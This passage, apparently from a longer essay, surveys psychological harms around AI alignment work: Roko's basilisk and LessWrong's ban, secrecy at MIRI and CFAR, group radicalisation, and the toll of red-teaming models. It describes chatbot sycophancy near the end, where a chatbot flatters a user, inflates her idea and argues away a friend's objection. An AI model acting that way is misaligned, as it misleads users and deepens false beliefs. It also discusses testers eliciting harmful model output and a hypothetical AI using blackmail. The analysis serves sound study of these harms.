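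The lack of shared knowledge is a more serious problem for Roko. Alice could tell a real threat from a bluff because she had read Bob's code, but Helen can't read the code of an AI that nobody has written. She has only a vague idea of it, and that idea and her fear would be the same whether or not the real AI was going to punish anyone. The AI's best plan is therefore to let her be afraid and never punish her. In the example where she often gives in, it would gain 50 units that way instead of 47. This objection holds even for a reader who is terrified and would do anything the AI wanted. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody on Earth had the knowledge needed to set themselves up for this sort of blackmail, even if they were trying to.

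Other possible AIs would make contrary demands. An AI might punish everyone who helped the first one, or reward everyone who ignored it, and some LessWrong users imagined an AI whose purpose was to prevent the basilisk. Critics of Pascal's wager similarly point out that another god might punish believers. The AIs' threats may not cancel out exactly, though. People are trying to build a benevolent AI and nobody is trying to build one that makes the opposite demands, so a defender could say that the first is more likely. But the objection still shows that Helen can't decide what to do based only on a tiny chance of terrible punishment, because she would face such a chance whatever she did.

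Yudkowsky also denied that an AI that tortured people could count as friendly, since torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. Roko could reply that he was warning that an AI designed to serve human values might still do something monstrous. That reply would have force against a crude utilitarian design, but less against a design that aims at what people would want on reflection, unless that includes being ruled by threats.

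### The worry that remains

People who still favour caution worry that somebody might repair Roko's argument, though they generally don't claim that his version works. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he was still reluctant to explain the obstacles to the argument working, in case a reader found a way round them, and that he was withholding others in case his reasoning had a flaw.

The underlying theory is unfinished. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has proved that theories like Yudkowsky's give in to blackmail, and nobody has formally worked out how agents could trade with each other while remaining immune to it. This is difficult because an agent that can commit to keeping a costly promise can also commit to carrying out a costly threat. The obvious solution, accepting mutually beneficial offers and refusing all blackmail, requires a precise way to tell them apart.

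Flat refusal may not be the only answer either. In a separate discussion of agents racing to commit themselves first, Yudkowsky considered two people dividing $10, where one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. He thought $5 was fair, so he would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 would then expect slightly less than $5, and would have done better to ask for the fair share. The same approach could in principle work against the basilisk if Helen were unlikely enough to give in that threatening her wasn't worthwhile.

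These are reasonable research questions about AI systems that can inspect one another's code, but they give a human reader little reason to be afraid. People know almost nothing specific about future superintelligences. A repaired argument would have to overcome that ignorance, and better decision theory wouldn't supply the missing knowledge.

### One person's nightmares

The first evidence that the argument hurt anyone is in Roko's own post, where Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". Roko said the person wished to remain anonymous.

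Reading the post therefore can't have caused the nightmares, which came before it. Much later, the person who had them sent a private message to a LessWrong member to correct the exaggerated accounts. They said that before and during a visiting fellowship at the institute in 2009–10, they had been anxious about a family of ideas that included timeless decision theory, blackmail across time and the possibility of living in a simulation, but not about the basilisk in particular. They wouldn't have called any of it a nervous breakdown, and thought an observer would have noticed little unusual. The anxieties had faded and hadn't been a problem for about ten years.

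The story grew as people repeated it, including on LessWrong itself. One user there recalled that a few people with obsessive-compulsive disorder had "allegedly" had nightmares after reading the post. In 2012 the *New York Observer* reported a rumour that LessWrong had removed the thread after a reader had a nervous breakdown. According to another article, Yudkowsky said that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Wikipedia's article on LessWrong then stated as fact that Yudkowsky had banned the topic because it "caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns".

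When LessWrong members checked the three references for that sentence, they found that one didn't mention breakdowns and another called them a rumour. The third was the article about several users, which quoted part of Yudkowsky's 2010 reply. In that reply, he said he wanted to avoid giving people "horrible nightmares", but he didn't mention anyone having a breakdown. The claim that several people broke down had grown out of one person's anxiety, and that person denied that any breakdown took place. Wikipedia has since removed the sentence.

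Some other evidence of distress comes from Roko himself, who later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He was presumably thinking of more than this one argument, and he had just been publicly scolded and had his post deleted, so it is hard to know how much of his regret was fear.

The most disturbing case is Ziz LaSota, a former LessWrong reader who founded a fringe group known as the Zizians, later linked to a series of killings. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted a blog entry in which she described coming to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This is better evidence than the rumours because she was describing her own beliefs. But her belief is nearly the reverse of Roko's, since his AI punishes people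 for failing to help. The entry shows that someone in the community took threats from future AIs seriously, but not that Roko's post was the cause, let alone that the idea led to violence.

The LessWrong writer Gwern, however, reported that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and complained that outsiders were confidently describing victims they had never met. Another longtime member had never heard of anyone reacting strongly to it, except with scorn. These statements are some evidence that serious distress was rare, but frightened readers had good reasons to keep quiet. During the ban, LessWrong's moderators might have deleted what they wrote, and people elsewhere would probably have laughed at them. It is fair to conclude that the argument and others like it have seriously troubled a small number of people, though nobody knows how many.

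### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky replied to the post almost at once, beginning "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." Much of the rest was in capitals. He told Roko that people must not think in detail about superintelligences deciding whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to carry out the blackmail. He thought the obvious course was to ignore every attempt at blackmail and to leave any worthwhile bargains with distant AIs to a Friendly AI. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic.

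He said he deleted it to spare people the nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. He added that he doubted anyone that foolish knew enough detail, and wasn't sure that he did either. So psychological harm was an explicit reason for the ban from the start, but most of the comment was about the danger that a threat might become real.

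Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would lead future AIs to torture people had promptly posted it publicly online. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's scenario might be correct. But he had immediately thought of a large class of similar ideas, and feared that some unknown variant might survive the obvious objections. He thought it didn't matter how likely these ideas were to be true, because reading about them could do nobody any good. He doesn't mention the nightmares in the passages that the Alignment Forum reproduces.

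The later account is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2010 comment, in which he wrote of potential motives and admitted that the necessary detail was probably missing. But readers could reasonably take the comment differently. In it, he told Roko that a person has to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and he did not plainly say that Roko's argument was wrong. Yudkowsky later called it an error not to have made clear that he didn't believe the argument.

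His claim that there was no benefit in reading about the idea is also doubtful, though it was probably true for people who had never met the idea. The person with the nightmares and everyone who had read the post before he deleted it already knew the argument, and an open discussion could have shown them the objections. Deleting the thread removed the refutations along with the argument, and gave readers who trusted Yudkowsky's judgement the impression that he found the argument dangerous. LessWrong users made this complaint by the end of 2010. One pointed out that somebody who respected Yudkowsky would be more frightened to hear him call an idea a basilisk than to hear him call it nonsense.

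In practice, people could mention that a topic was forbidden but couldn't say what it was. Some users suggested a warning in the site's introductory pages, but others replied that this would make new members go looking for the secret. One new member said he had gone looking and couldn't see what the fuss was about. Someone proposed asking people about their beliefs before letting them read the forbidden material, so that those likely to regret it could be warned.

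Another user compared the situation to a small group in the early 1970s who have thought of tiny self-copying machines that might destroy the world. Some of them want to keep quiet until they know whether such machines are possible, but nobody outside the group can help answer that without hearing about the idea. He thought LessWrong's theorists had put themselves in the same position, and that their caution was slowing down the theory that would have shown their fear to be an illusion.

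### The publicity that followed

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the episode to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. RationalWiki is a website that criticises what its contributors regard as pseudoscience and crank ideas. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong users accepted the argument. As the entry grew into its own article, its editors mistakenly thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's programme, when he had been attacking it. They were missing much of the context, and LessWrong users couldn't supply it on their own site. For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the subject.

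In 2014 the basilisk appeared in the webcomic *xkcd*, and *Slate* ran an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The article said that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises, and that this made the idea "quite literally forbidden knowledge". The Alignment Forum objects that neither this article nor similar ones cited any evidence for such beliefs apart from the moderation itself. The Alignment Forum is part of LessWrong's own circle and has a reputation to defend, but it appears to be right that the evidence was thin.

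The ban lasted until October 2015, when LessWrong put up a page explaining the argument. By then the basilisk was known outside the site. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video that year, and in 2018 Elon Musk came up with the same pun, which led to their relationship and more press coverage. A stage play followed, and the television series *Black Mirror* referred to the basilisk in 2025.

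The ban very likely brought the argument more readers than it kept away. *Slate*'s article depended on the idea being forbidden, and without the ban Roko's post might have drawn critical comments and been forgotten. But this can't be tested, and the story of a machine that tortures those who don't serve it is memorable in itself. People went on retelling it after the ban had ended. The Alignment Forum is rightly cautious about drawing general lessons from one strange case, though it recommends that anyone holding a really dangerous idea avoid suppressing it visibly. It cites Bostrom's remark that the best response to a hazard is often to carry on as though it didn't exist.

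A very large number of people have now come across the basilisk through comics, songs and magazine articles, and few have said that it harmed them, which suggests that the argument is not dangerous to people in general. However, most of them had never heard of timeless decision theory and met the idea as a joke or a curiosity, so their reactions are a poor guide to how it would affect a young researcher who accepts nearly all of the premises and already feels guilty.

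### The written deletion policy

While the ban was in force, Yudkowsky wrote down the informal rules he had been using to delete posts. They covered spam, harassment, the publication of personal information, persistent trolling and information hazards. The clause on information hazards seems to have excluded psychological harm as a reason for deletion. A commenter quoted it as specifying "not mental health reasons" and concluded that the policy did not cover the basilisk. The people who replied to him had the policy in front of them, and none disputed the quotation.

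One of them defended the exclusion, writing that a true basilisk wouldn't be a risk to mental health, or not only that, because it would endanger anyone who knew the argument, however robust they were. This fits Yudkowsky's later explanation that he deleted Roko's post because some version of the threat might be real, not because it distressed readers. A separate clause let moderators delete discussion of any topic they had asked people to drop. Another commenter observed that this clause covered the basilisk and made most of the other rules redundant.

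Yudkowsky's example of harmful information was an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with flashing red and blue lights that could induce epileptic seizures. According to the policy, 685 children went to hospital, most of whom had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode. Commenters found no support for the claim about news reports. According to one account, 618 were taken to hospital within about forty minutes of the flashes, before the news coverage, and a later wave of unknown size followed after several stations replayed the sequence. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The same account attributed many of the cases to mass hysteria. If that is right, his example of a hazard unrelated to mental health was largely psychological.

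LessWrong's page on Bostrom's term now takes a broader view, and one of its examples is an idea that "causes great mental harm to people". The page also includes a request that users discuss the phenomenon there without posting actual hazards. The moderators now focus more on tangible dangers. *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*, which began as a reply to a user who wanted a post deleted, mentions AI capabilities and biological weapons as areas where the site's engineers had considered publishing material in stages. Staged publication would let a few people check a piece of writing before everyone else could see it, an opportunity Roko's readers never had.

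## Whether isolation, secrecy and group pressure cause the harm

Roko's readers came across a frightening argument on a website, but people who work on alignment often hear such arguments from a boss, a housemate or a close friend. Some who have left these circles think the people around them did them more harm than the arguments did. If they are right, banning a topic would not remove the cause of the harm, and a ban that stopped colleagues from talking to each other might make it worse.

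### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, who became a researcher at MIRI in 2015, thought most of what people found bad about Leverage Research had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Leverage was a Bay Area group that hoped to save the world partly by transforming its members psychologically. Taylor described her own experience in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), a response to Zoe Curzi's account of her time at Leverage.

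Taylor enjoyed her work at MIRI at first and did some of her best research there. Then, in 2017, MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and the organisation became very secretive. Many of her colleagues moved to secret projects. Researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to admit it. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. Taylor wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, but people discouraged her on the grounds that open discussion would bring it sooner and make it more dangerous.

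The ideas themselves were also grim. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor wrote that thinking about AI systems torturing people was part of her job. Her boss, Nate Soares, talked about "hellscapes" that an AI could create if it knew consciousness mattered but badly misunderstood what people want. MIRI's leaders studied the mathematics of extortion and kept the details private. They thought the torture scenarios were unlikely but bad enough to affect their decisions.

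Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. Three or four months later she took a psychedelic drug, lost three nights' sleep in a row and began to hallucinate. During the psychosis that followed, she believed that she was intrinsically evil, that she might have started World War III and that she was in a hell of her own making. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house, and then had months of severe depression.

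She thought the main problem was having frightening ideas while "not being able to talk about these things most of the time", rather than the ideas themselves. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to think that an ordinary act like writing a blog post could help destroy the world, so she found it unsurprising that she came to believe she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her own mind. The secrecy also led her to spend a lot of time wondering whether her own motives were bad, because withholding information from people makes most sense if they would misuse it.

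Taylor's account is good evidence of what she believed and the order of events, but weaker evidence of what caused her psychosis. The content of a delusion often comes from a person's surroundings, so a priest might become convinced that he is damned even if theology didn't make him ill. Similarly, Taylor's job may explain why she imagined creating hell without explaining why she became psychotic.

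She also didn't regret going to MIRI. She thought ordinary companies often damage their employees too, and she had no reason to believe that Google or a university would have been better for her.

### Replies from MIRI and CFAR

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood on several points. He recalled that they had often miscommunicated before she left.

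One conversation with Soares mattered a great deal to Taylor. As she remembered it, he told her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available and somebody only had to put them together. He wouldn't say how because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself. Taylor, who had a master's degree from Stanford and had studied machine learning, found this expectation completely ridiculous. She concluded that the people around her were claiming to have knowledge that could end the world. Soares later said he hadn't meant that the pieces were likely to be available, and hadn't thought either of them was likely to produce a working design. Taylor still thought her interpretation had been reasonable.

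Four years later, Soares and Taylor still disagreed about what he had meant. An open discussion among colleagues in 2017 might have settled it, because others could have said whether they had heard the same thing. But speaking openly doesn't always clear up a misunderstanding. Soares recalled trying at the time to correct a different one, in which Taylor took "we" to mean MIRI when he meant humanity, and the correction apparently failed.

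The claims about CFAR mostly concern "debugging", the community's word for conversations meant to find and fix problems in someone's thinking or motivation. Taylor wrote that Anna Salamon, who then led CFAR, did a lot of it, and that senior people could debug junior ones and call them defensive if they objected. Taylor had also heard that debugging was mixed up with disputes over who should stay at the organisation. Someone who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020 described a very different experience. He said he had sought out most of these conversations himself and could easily avoid them, and that nobody had pressured him to take drugs. Both accounts could be right, because a confident employee and a frightened visitor may experience the same invitation differently.

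Salamon conceded part of the complaint in a comment that Taylor quotes, writing that she had "hoarded information to have more control of people" and over what they could do about CFAR's plans. Because this admission reflects badly on her, it is probably the best evidence that some of the secrecy served purposes other than safety.

### A dispute about which group was responsible

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with LessWrong readers, commented on Taylor's first post that she had left out the most important influence, her membership in a circle around Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI. According to Alexander, Vassar told people that MIRI, CFAR and society in general were corrupt, and tried to free them from this through difficult conversations and sometimes a lot of psychedelic drugs. Alexander claimed that most and maybe all of the people whose psychoses Taylor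 described had been involved with either this circle or Ziz LaSota's. He thought MIRI and CFAR were connected to the psychoses mainly because Vassar's circle recruited from the people around them. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this.

Alexander later added a correction after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with him. Both agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community, and that Vassar had influenced some of the people there but might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people then spread, but Vassar still denied this.

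Taylor disputed most of the original comment. She had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. She already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully, and discussing it with him was a relief. When she became ill, friends looked after her at home for about a week and then decided, while in contact with Vassar, that she needed a hospital. She also knew of two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic without talking much to either Vassar or LaSota.

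Three other people who had been through psychosis and had some contact with Vassar also commented publicly. One mainly blamed casual drug use, which Vassar had told them off for. Another said Vassar had nothing to do with causing the episode. The third had been fixated on Vassar while psychotic but had rarely spoken to him, and listed many causes, especially extreme physical and mental stress and "exposure to various intense memes". They may be wrong about what made them ill, but they knew much more about it than most of the people discussing them.

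As with the basilisk, people got details wrong when they repeated the story. *The speed of rumor* (2022) corrects someone's account of Vassar's advice on drugs. Vassar had encouraged its writer to take psychedelics, but at ordinary doses. Someone who had a psychotic break had reported taking high doses, but had not said that Vassar encouraged it.

Alexander and Taylor disagree about which group caused the harm, but both put much of the blame on how people treated each other. A commenter who had talked to Vassar suggested that some people believe they are good because they work on alignment, and may conclude that they are evil if a persuasive critic convinces them the work is a sham. This is a guess, but it fits the extreme guilt that Taylor described. If it is right, neither the alignment arguments nor the critic would have been enough alone to cause the harm.

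### What secrecy does to someone who is worried

In November 2018, more than a year after Taylor left, MIRI announced that it would keep most new research private unless it decided to release a particular result. It worried that some of its findings might help others build dangerous AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to publish. Its stated reasons did not include protecting anyone's mental health. The formal policy can't have contributed to Taylor's psychosis, but the informal practices she described came from similar fears.

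A policy like this can make a worried person feel worse even if it is justified. Suppose Helen, the programmer who can't take an evening off, joins a group with similar rules. A senior colleague tells her that an unpublished result makes catastrophe more likely. She isn't allowed to see the result, so she can't check it for mistakes. She can't ask the person at the next desk, who may be working on it. Her old friends don't know the subject, and explaining her fear to them might break the rules. Her colleagues look grave at lunch, and she takes this as confirmation, though most of them may have heard only what she heard. She also can't judge whether the secrecy is necessary, because that depends on the hidden result. Taylor made this last complaint about MIRI, and it holds whether or not MIRI's leaders were right about the danger.

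Many people keep secrets at work without becoming ill, including weapons engineers and doctors. Unlike Helen, though, a doctor can usually discuss a distressing case with colleagues who know the facts. This suggests that a research group could protect dangerous results without forbidding people to talk about their fears. For instance, it could choose someone who has seen the secret work and doesn't manage anyone, and let researchers ask that person whether their fears are realistic. The closest thing Taylor could recall was MIRI's leaders referring her to Salamon for advice on coping psychologically with secrecy. She didn't go because she didn't trust Salamon to put her interests first.

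Secrecy can also hide evidence about the harm. Taylor wrote that LaSota once made her promise secrecy before telling her about the circumstances of a community member's suicide, on the grounds that the story contained an information hazard. Taylor later saw this use of the term as a way to cover up how the person had died. There are good reasons to describe a suicide carefully, but people who suspect that an idea contributed to a death can't find out whether they are right if nobody may discuss the death.

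### How groups drift towards extremes

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed a more general explanation in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023). ("EAs" are effective altruists, and "rationalists" are members of the community around LessWrong.) He had in mind Leverage and the group around LaSota, as well as FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to effective altruism that collapsed in 2022. His leading guess was that members of such groups compete to signal their virtue while the more moderate members leave, a process called evaporative cooling, and that together these make the group more extreme.

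In a virtue-signalling race, people gain standing by appearing more devoted than those around them. If everybody in a group gives 10% of their income, giving 10% earns no extra respect, so somebody gives 20%. Others follow because they don't want to look half-hearted. Each person may privately think the new standard is excessive, but nobody wants to be the first to say so.

The term "evaporative cooling" compares a group to a liquid, which cools because its fastest molecules escape. Moderate members leave when the group becomes uncomfortable for them, and the average member becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose ten people have levels of devotion from 1 to 10, so the average is 5.5. The three least devoted leave, and the average rises to 7. Members at levels 4 and 5 now stand out as the least committed, and when they leave too, the average rises to 8. The five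 who left were also the most likely to object to the next demand, and the race can then start again from a higher standard.

Habryka gave his explanation of these cases no more than a 50% chance of being right. He thought groups also sometimes go wrong because people with very unusual minds gain power and set bad incentives, and he mentioned sexual competition and lead poisoning as other possible causes.

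In this model, the content of the beliefs matters less than how people compete over them, and Habryka discussed religions in the same terms. Alignment may still intensify this competition more than most subjects. Members of a chess club can compete over who practises most, but they don't usually think people could die if they miss an evening. If the future of humanity is at stake, no sacrifice is obviously large enough to end the competition. However, the model explains distorted thinking better than illness, since it shows how someone might come to accept an absurd duty or excuse a crime, but not why someone would begin to hallucinate.

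Ozy Brennan's 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, focuses more on who joins and what members do to each other. Like Sotala, Brennan thinks the promise of Yudkowsky's Sequences appeals especially to people with serious problems they desperately need to solve. Some members of the dysfunctional groups were rich and stable, but most were in precarious positions, for example mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep.

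At Leverage, some research groups fell into a cycle of abuse in which "everyone was a victim and everyone was a perpetrator". A trainer who couldn't sleep because a debugging session had given her panic attacks might then break somebody else down in a six-hour session. This cycle can occur without a cruel leader, as long as people believe the treatment works and take its painful effects as a reason for more of it.

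In Habryka's account, moderates leave when the group becomes too demanding. Many of the recruits Brennan describes would find leaving hard, because they might lose their home, income and friends at once. If both accounts are right, the people with the most alternatives leave first, and those who remain are more committed and less able to leave.

Brennan also reports that some of Leverage's research groups stayed basically normal to the end. The groups had the same employer and much the same ideology, so ideology alone can't easily explain why their outcomes were so different. Leverage didn't assign people to groups at random, though, so the worst groups may have started with the most troubled members.

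Both Habryka's and Alexander's explanations describe the group around LaSota as a splinter group that turned against the wider community. By 2025, some of its associates were facing murder charges. The charges don't prove guilt, and even convictions wouldn't show whether the group, ideas about AI or something else had shaped the defendants' judgement.

### What each cause predicts

If one cause does most of the harm, it should leave a pattern that the others don't.

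| Suspected cause | Pattern to expect | What the published cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | People who know the arguments best fare worst, wherever they live and work | Most people around MIRI and CFAR had no psychotic break, on Taylor's own account |
| Secrecy and isolation | People get worse when they can't talk and better when they can | Taylor reports both, but she is one person |
| Group pressure | Intense groups with other beliefs do similar harm, and groups with the same beliefs differ | Leverage fits both parts |
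| Overwork and lost sleep | Episodes follow long hours or sleepless nights, whatever the subject | Taylor lost sleep first, but had no overbooked calendar at MIRI |
| Drugs | Episodes mostly follow drug use | Taylor and one other person report drug use, while another says he refused psychedelics |
| Prior illness | People who fall ill have usually been ill before | Too few people have published their histories |
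| Selection | Newcomers already have high rates of illness | Nobody has compared newcomers with other people |

Taylor's case doesn't show which of these factors caused her psychosis. The ideas, the secrecy and the social conflict all came before it, but the drug and the lost sleep came much closer to its onset and are the obvious candidates for a trigger. However, she took the drug partly to fix several deep mental problems at once, in a community where self-improvement was a major focus. If MIRI and her friends had made her desperate to fix herself, they could have contributed to the psychosis even if the drug triggered it.

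The number of cases is also hard to interpret. Taylor counted at least three psychiatric hospitalisations besides her own in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR, and another person who became very paranoid. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the circle. Suppose one person in 2,000 is normally hospitalised with psychosis each year (an invented figure). A community of 3,000 would then average three cases in two years, so four would be unremarkable. A circle of 150 would average 0.15, so four would be more than 25 times the expected number. People drew the boundary of this circle after they knew who had fallen ill, so they could easily have drawn it too tightly around the cases.

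In a later discussion, *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, Lopez complained that the community was too relaxed about its high rate of psychosis. Salamon replied that many of the bad episodes had happened on the periphery, in group houses where most residents were unemployed and so lacked the stabilising influence of a job. If this is right, it is evidence against the ideas being the sole cause, since full-time researchers presumably think about them most. But illness may make it harder to get or keep a job, so unemployment could be a result of illness as well as a cause. Salamon also had a stake in the problem lying outside CFAR, though she had once spent more than 200 hours dealing with psychosis in the community, and few people have seen more of these cases.

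She described one way the ideas might make a bad setting worse. She believed, mostly from hearsay, that people in several groups on the outskirts of the community had tolerated harmful or crazy behaviour because somebody claimed it had a chance of helping with AI. If so, people used the belief in high stakes as an excuse, and the belief would have done little harm in a household where no one was mistreating anyone. A ban on discussing AI catastrophe might remove that excuse, but so might a rule that no goal justifies such treatment.

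Another participant in the discussion thought the first explanation had to be selection, because people who readily abandon the beliefs of everyone around them may be less stable to begin with. This participant could hardly recall a severe episode in recent years among people they knew, and generally turned away event applicants who showed strong signs of instability. Lopez agreed that selection was strong, but said that even in vulnerable people something triggers a psychotic episode, and she thought the community's ideas were often involved.

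Her point matters for prevention because a practice that harms only vulnerable people can still be changed to protect them, just as a school can protect children with peanut allergies by changing what it serves for lunch. CFAR has made such a change. It used to teach "internal double crux", an exercise in which conflicting parts of a person's mind argue with each other. Salamon came to believe, from several anecdotes, that it tended to leave people less healthy, particularly if they used it often. In some people, the part that wanted to save the world learned to trick the other parts into giving way. She successfully campaigned to remove the exercise from the workshops.

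## What testing AI models and talking to them at length does to researchers

AI companies can't drop red-teaming as easily as CFAR could drop a harmful workshop exercise, because developers use this hostile testing to find what to fix in their models. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done this work, wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 that it takes "a deep emotional toll", and that they would remember one image of a dead face for far too long. Such images can upset people who have no theory of superintelligence and no demanding group of friends.

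### Playing the attacker

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming is a workplace hazard. In their account, a tester plays a malicious user, imagines the harm that user could do, gets the model to produce harmful output, documents how she did it and starts again. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, she may have to learn white supremacists' coded language and use it convincingly.

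Unlike content moderators, red-teamers help create the material they have to read, and they succeed only when the model does something bad. Pendse and colleagues call this work "interactional labor" and think it can cause moral injury, the guilt and shame that follow doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. They also list poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, constant watchfulness and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

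They didn't measure any of these harms. They relied on press accounts, earlier research and analogies with other people who take part in harm. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress, though they knew she wasn't real. The comparison with soldiers is weak, because red-teaming a model doesn't kill anyone. The virtual learner is a closer match, but the stress was milder when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do, and stress during an experiment is very different from lasting illness.

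### What studies of testers have found

Much of the evidence behind the list of harms comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content and interviewed 22. Some participants' accounts support the idea that playing the attacker contributes to the harm. The study found that the better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. One tester liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them.

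Survey respondents reported milder effects than the interviewees did. They rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" on average, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red-teaming, and only four of those did red-teaming exclusively. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on the material, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. The survey therefore can't show whether an hour of red-teaming is worse for people than an hour of moderation.

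In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people from regional South Korean universities, which many Koreans look down on, to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to insult people like themselves. Distress rose sharply from before the session to after it, by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes (d = 1.08), and negative emotions rose almost as much. Self-esteem and positive emotions didn't change significantly. Fourteen of the 20 said the session was too short, but five had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

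This is good evidence that red-teaming can upset people for a short time. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a difficult task under observation. Participants who found the task more frustrating did tend to have a larger rise in negative emotions. The researchers also excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, so the results may understate the risk to vulnerable people. They may overstate the risk to professional testers, few of whom spend their time collecting insults aimed at themselves.

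In an earlier Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people who read and rated transcripts of other people's attacks reported almost the opposite. They had low levels of negative emotion and higher levels of positive emotion, and some called the task fun. They could preview and skip conversations, and they shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff. The well-being survey was optional. The result shows that reading harmful output needn't be miserable, but it is weak evidence about the effects of inventing attacks for years.

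The nearest evidence on long-term effects comes from content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that about 26% of 166 moderators working for international contractors scored above a questionnaire's cutoff for probable PTSD. A similar share of the study's 19 American moderators did, but when trained assessors interviewed the Americans, only one met the criteria for current PTSD. This suggests that surveys relying on questionnaires alone can overstate distress. The interviews still found some harm, as three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, compared with none of 26 data labellers and technical support workers.

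The number of hours moderators spent on distressing content each day didn't reliably predict their symptoms, perhaps because most spent only two to four. The strongest predictor was frequent negative thoughts, and Gauthier and colleagues give "My future is bleak" as an example. An alignment researcher may already believe this when she starts the job, because of her forecast about AI. It is unknown whether that would make her more vulnerable. Negative thoughts can also be an early symptom of depression, and nobody assessed the moderators before they started work.

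These studies mostly cover moderators, labellers and members of the public. An alignment researcher who tests whether a model will deceive its overseers may read hundreds of transcripts without seeing any gore or abuse, so the results on exposure to violent or hateful content may not apply to her.

### Protecting testers

Pendse and colleagues looked for protective practices in four occupations that share some part of a red-teamer's work.

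| Occupation | What it has in common with red-teaming | What testers could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing cruel or traumatised people | "De-roling", or deliberately returning to one's own identity, and discussing how the role felt. Remote testers could use a separate computer profile for attacks |
| Mental health professionals | Facing an endless supply of possible harm | Varied assignments, and seeing one's work as part of a larger effort |
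| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing scenes | Learning one's own warning signs, limiting exposure, and a ritual before and after each session |
| Content moderators | Reviewing such material again and again | Muting sound or shrinking images, paid peer supporters, and news of what the work has prevented |

They didn't try any of these practices on red-teamers. Talking to colleagues has better support than most of the practices, since a survey of moderators that they cite linked it to lower distress. The survey found no such link for using mental health services, but people who feel worse may be more likely to seek help, which would hide any benefit.

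Pendse and colleagues point out that testers' confidentiality agreements may not cover how the work made them feel, so testers at different companies could still support each other. They also recommend secure employment, because many testers are contractors without health benefits.

Managers also decide who does the most distressing work. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, and found that most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. Red-teamers were often students or recent graduates. One of the two women interviewed said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one workplace, but a company could reduce the harm she describes by sharing out the work.

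Automated testing gives researchers limited protection from disturbing material. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) notes that people who review the output of automated attacks see much the same material as manual testers. Its authors had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm.

### How a chatbot can strengthen a false theory

Conversations that researchers enjoy can also harm them. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which is called sycophancy. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) traces this to training that rewards answers people rate highly, since people often like to hear that they are right. A chatbot adapts to the user's tone and assumptions even when friends or clinicians might express doubt.

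Suppose Helen thinks she may have found a way to align a superintelligent AI. Her conversations could go like this:

1. She describes a rough idea, and the chatbot calls it promising.
2. The chatbot restates the idea in technical language, with definitions and equations.
3. The new version looks like progress to her, although nobody has tested anything.
4. She returns more confident, and the chatbot's replies become more confident too.
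5. A friend raises an objection. She pastes it into the conversation, and the chatbot explains why the friend is mistaken.
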